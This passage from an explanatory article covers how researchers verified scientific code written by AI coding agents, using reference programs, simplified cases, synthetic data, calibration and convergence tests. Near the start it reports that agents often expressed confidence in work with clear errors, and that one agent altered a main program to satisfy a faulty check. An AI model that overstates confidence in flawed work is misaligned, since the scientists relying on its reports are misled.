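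The report's praise for agents therefore needs some caution. Its account of their failures is more persuasive because it goes against the company's interest. The agents handled well-defined requests quickly but could not reliably judge whether their work was scientifically valid, and they often expressed confidence in work with clear errors.

The exception was HI.SIM, a program that simulates DNA sequencing data. After the first prompt, the agent worked with essentially no human help and made the program about 31 percent faster while keeping its output byte-for-byte identical. The agent could check that the output was unchanged because comparing two files takes no scientific judgement.

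In the other seven projects, people spent much of their effort deciding what counted as correct and building the checks. The last small differences often took the most work to resolve. One project involved MHCflurry, a model that predicts which protein fragments the immune system is likely to encounter. In early 2026, its maintainers had Claude Code and Codex move it from one machine-learning library to another, which changed nearly 10,000 lines. The two libraries have different default settings, such as how they handle the edges of the input, so networks that looked identical gave slightly different predictions. The team required the new version to match the old one within a very small tolerance on 315 test cases.

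The agents took turns writing and reviewing code, and each caught errors the other missed. Their reviews also sometimes led to unnecessary code, which introduced new bugs. Getting the two versions to agree took a great deal of human questioning.

The checking code can also be wrong. HelixForge inserts known mutations into real DNA data so that researchers can test software that looks for mutations. One of the project's checks reported an imbalance that did not exist, and the agent changed the main program in response, although the fault was in the check.

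### Checks that need little or no known answer

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish evidence that comes from a person's exchange with an AI tool from independent evidence that comes from outside it. The first kind comes from running the code, looking at its output and asking the same tool for an explanation. The second can come from an older program, a hand calculation or a colleague.

If an older program does the same job, comparing its output with the new program's is often the easiest check. One of the eight teams rewrote STAR, a program that finds where fragments of RNA belong in a genome. On 10,000 fragments from yeast, the new program agreed with STAR more than 99.8 percent of the time on the five properties that the team compared. The team then ran the new program inside a standard analysis pipeline and found more faults, including one that added 33 to the quality scores and doubled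 the reported average. The first comparison could not have caught this fault because it did not include quality scores. An older program may also have bugs, which a faithful copy will repeat.

Without an older program, a scientist can simplify the problem until the answer is obvious. In the SciCode problem about particles held in traps by laser light, three models gave three wrong formulas for how fast a particle vibrates. Setting either the trap's stiffness or the coupling between particles to zero leaves a simple spring, whose frequency is the square root of stiffness over mass. With a mass of 1:

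| Test case | Correct | Formula without the trap | Formula without the coupling | Formula with the trap doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap 1, no coupling | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.41 |
| No trap, coupling 0.44 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0 | 0.66 |

The first case exposes two of the wrong formulas, but only the second exposes the one without the coupling, because each case tests only the part of the formula that remains in it.

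A scientist can also make up data with a known answer and see whether the program finds it. This would have caught the smoothing mistake. Suppose the correct smoothing was a moving average over 5 samples, and the test signal was zero except for one spike of height 10. The correct program would turn the spike into a plateau 5 samples wide and 2 high, while a 10-sample window would make the plateau 10 wide and 1 high. Two spikes close together would have shown that the program wasn't merging events.

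Statistical programs need many such tests, because any single estimate can be off by chance. One of the eight teams added new methods to its version of bayesm, a package for Bayesian statistics. The first versions gave plausible averages but were defective. Simulation-based calibration was one of the checks that exposed the defects. The researcher draws true values at random from the model's starting assumptions, generates data from them, runs the program, and repeats this many times. The program's 90 percent ranges should contain the true value about 90 percent of the time. If they contain it only 70 percent of the time, the ranges are too narrow. Simulated data are usually tidier than real data, however. The team behind RustQC, which checks the quality of RNA data, found many unusual cases only when it ran the program on large public datasets.

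Some problems have a quantity that must stay constant, such as the total energy of a mass on a frictionless spring. The simplest way to simulate the spring uses the speed and force at the start of each time step for the whole step. If the mass and stiffness are both 1, this multiplies the energy by 1 + h² at every step of length h. With h = 0.01, the energy is 10.5 percent too high after 1,000 steps, but the swings are only about 5 percent too wide, which is easy to miss on a plot. Printing the energy at the start and end reveals this error, but not a wrong stiffness, because the program would then conserve the energy of a different spring.

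### A convergence check

Programs that solve equations in small steps allow another check, which is to make the steps smaller and measure how quickly the error shrinks. Take the equation y′ = −y, which describes radioactive decay, starting from y = 1. At t = 1 the exact answer is e⁻¹, or about 0.36788. The midpoint method calculates the slope at the start of a step, uses it to estimate y halfway through, and then uses the slope at that halfway point for the whole step:

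$$k_1 = f(y_n), \qquad k_2 = f\!\left(y_n + \tfrac{h}{2}k_1\right), \qquad y_{n+1} = y_n + h\,k_2$$

Here f(y) is the slope, which is −y in this case. Suppose a generated program contains one slip:

```python
def step(y, h):
    k1 = -y
    k2 = -(y + h/2 * k1)
    return y + h * k1      # should be h * k2
```

With h = 0.1, the starting slope is −1, the halfway estimate is 0.95 and the slope there is −0.95. The correct method therefore gives 0.905 after one step, close to the exact 0.9048. The faulty program reuses the starting slope and gives 0.9. These are the errors at t = 1:

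| Step h | Error, faulty program | Error, correct program |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0192 | 0.00066 |
| 0.05 | 0.0094 | 0.00016 |
| 0.025 | 0.0046 | 0.00004 |

Halving the step divides the faulty program's error by about 2 and the correct program's by about 4. The midpoint method is second-order, which means that its error shrinks with the square of the step, so a ratio of 2 instead of 4 shows that something is wrong.

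The plot would not show the error, because both curves fall smoothly from 1 to between 0.34 and 0.37. The faulty program also gets closer to the right answer as the steps shrink, so it would pass a test with tiny steps and a loose tolerance. But it needs about 280 steps to match the accuracy the correct program reaches in 10, which matters when each step of a simulation takes minutes.

The check also works on equations with no known exact solution, by comparing the results with each other, if the method's expected order is known and the solution is smooth. The faulty program's results at the three step sizes are 0.34868, 0.35849 and 0.36323. The gaps between them are 0.0098 and 0.0047, a ratio of about 2. For the correct program the gaps are 0.00050 and 0.00012, a ratio of about 4.

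A convergence test checks the numerical method but not whether the program solves the right equation. If the program solved y′ = −2y by mistake with a correct midpoint method, the gaps between successive results would still shrink by a factor of about 4, but the results would settle near 0.135. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the equation in the code with the one in the paper, or try a case with a known answer.

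### Do ready-made checks help an agent?

Ning, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rules to Tools*, tested whether ready-made checks of this kind help an agent repair faulty programs for SciCode problems. Every agent used the same DeepSeek model, could run Python, and received the same written requirements, with test inputs and tolerances. Some also received a program that carried out the checks. One check rotated a calculated field and tested whether its values still agreed. Another substituted the result into the equation and measured the difference between the two sides.

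On 15 problems, the agents with the ready-made checks completed 29 of 30 repairs, and those without them completed 26 of 30. That difference could easily be chance, and in a separate comparison on 12 problems each group completed 13 of 24. The agents may already have had most of what they needed in the written requirements, which they could turn into code themselves.

For seven of the problems, Ning and colleagues also measured how well the checks found errors. The 14 checks accepted every correct program and caught all seven faults that the researchers had inserted. But they flagged only one of the seven failed programs that the agents had to repair.
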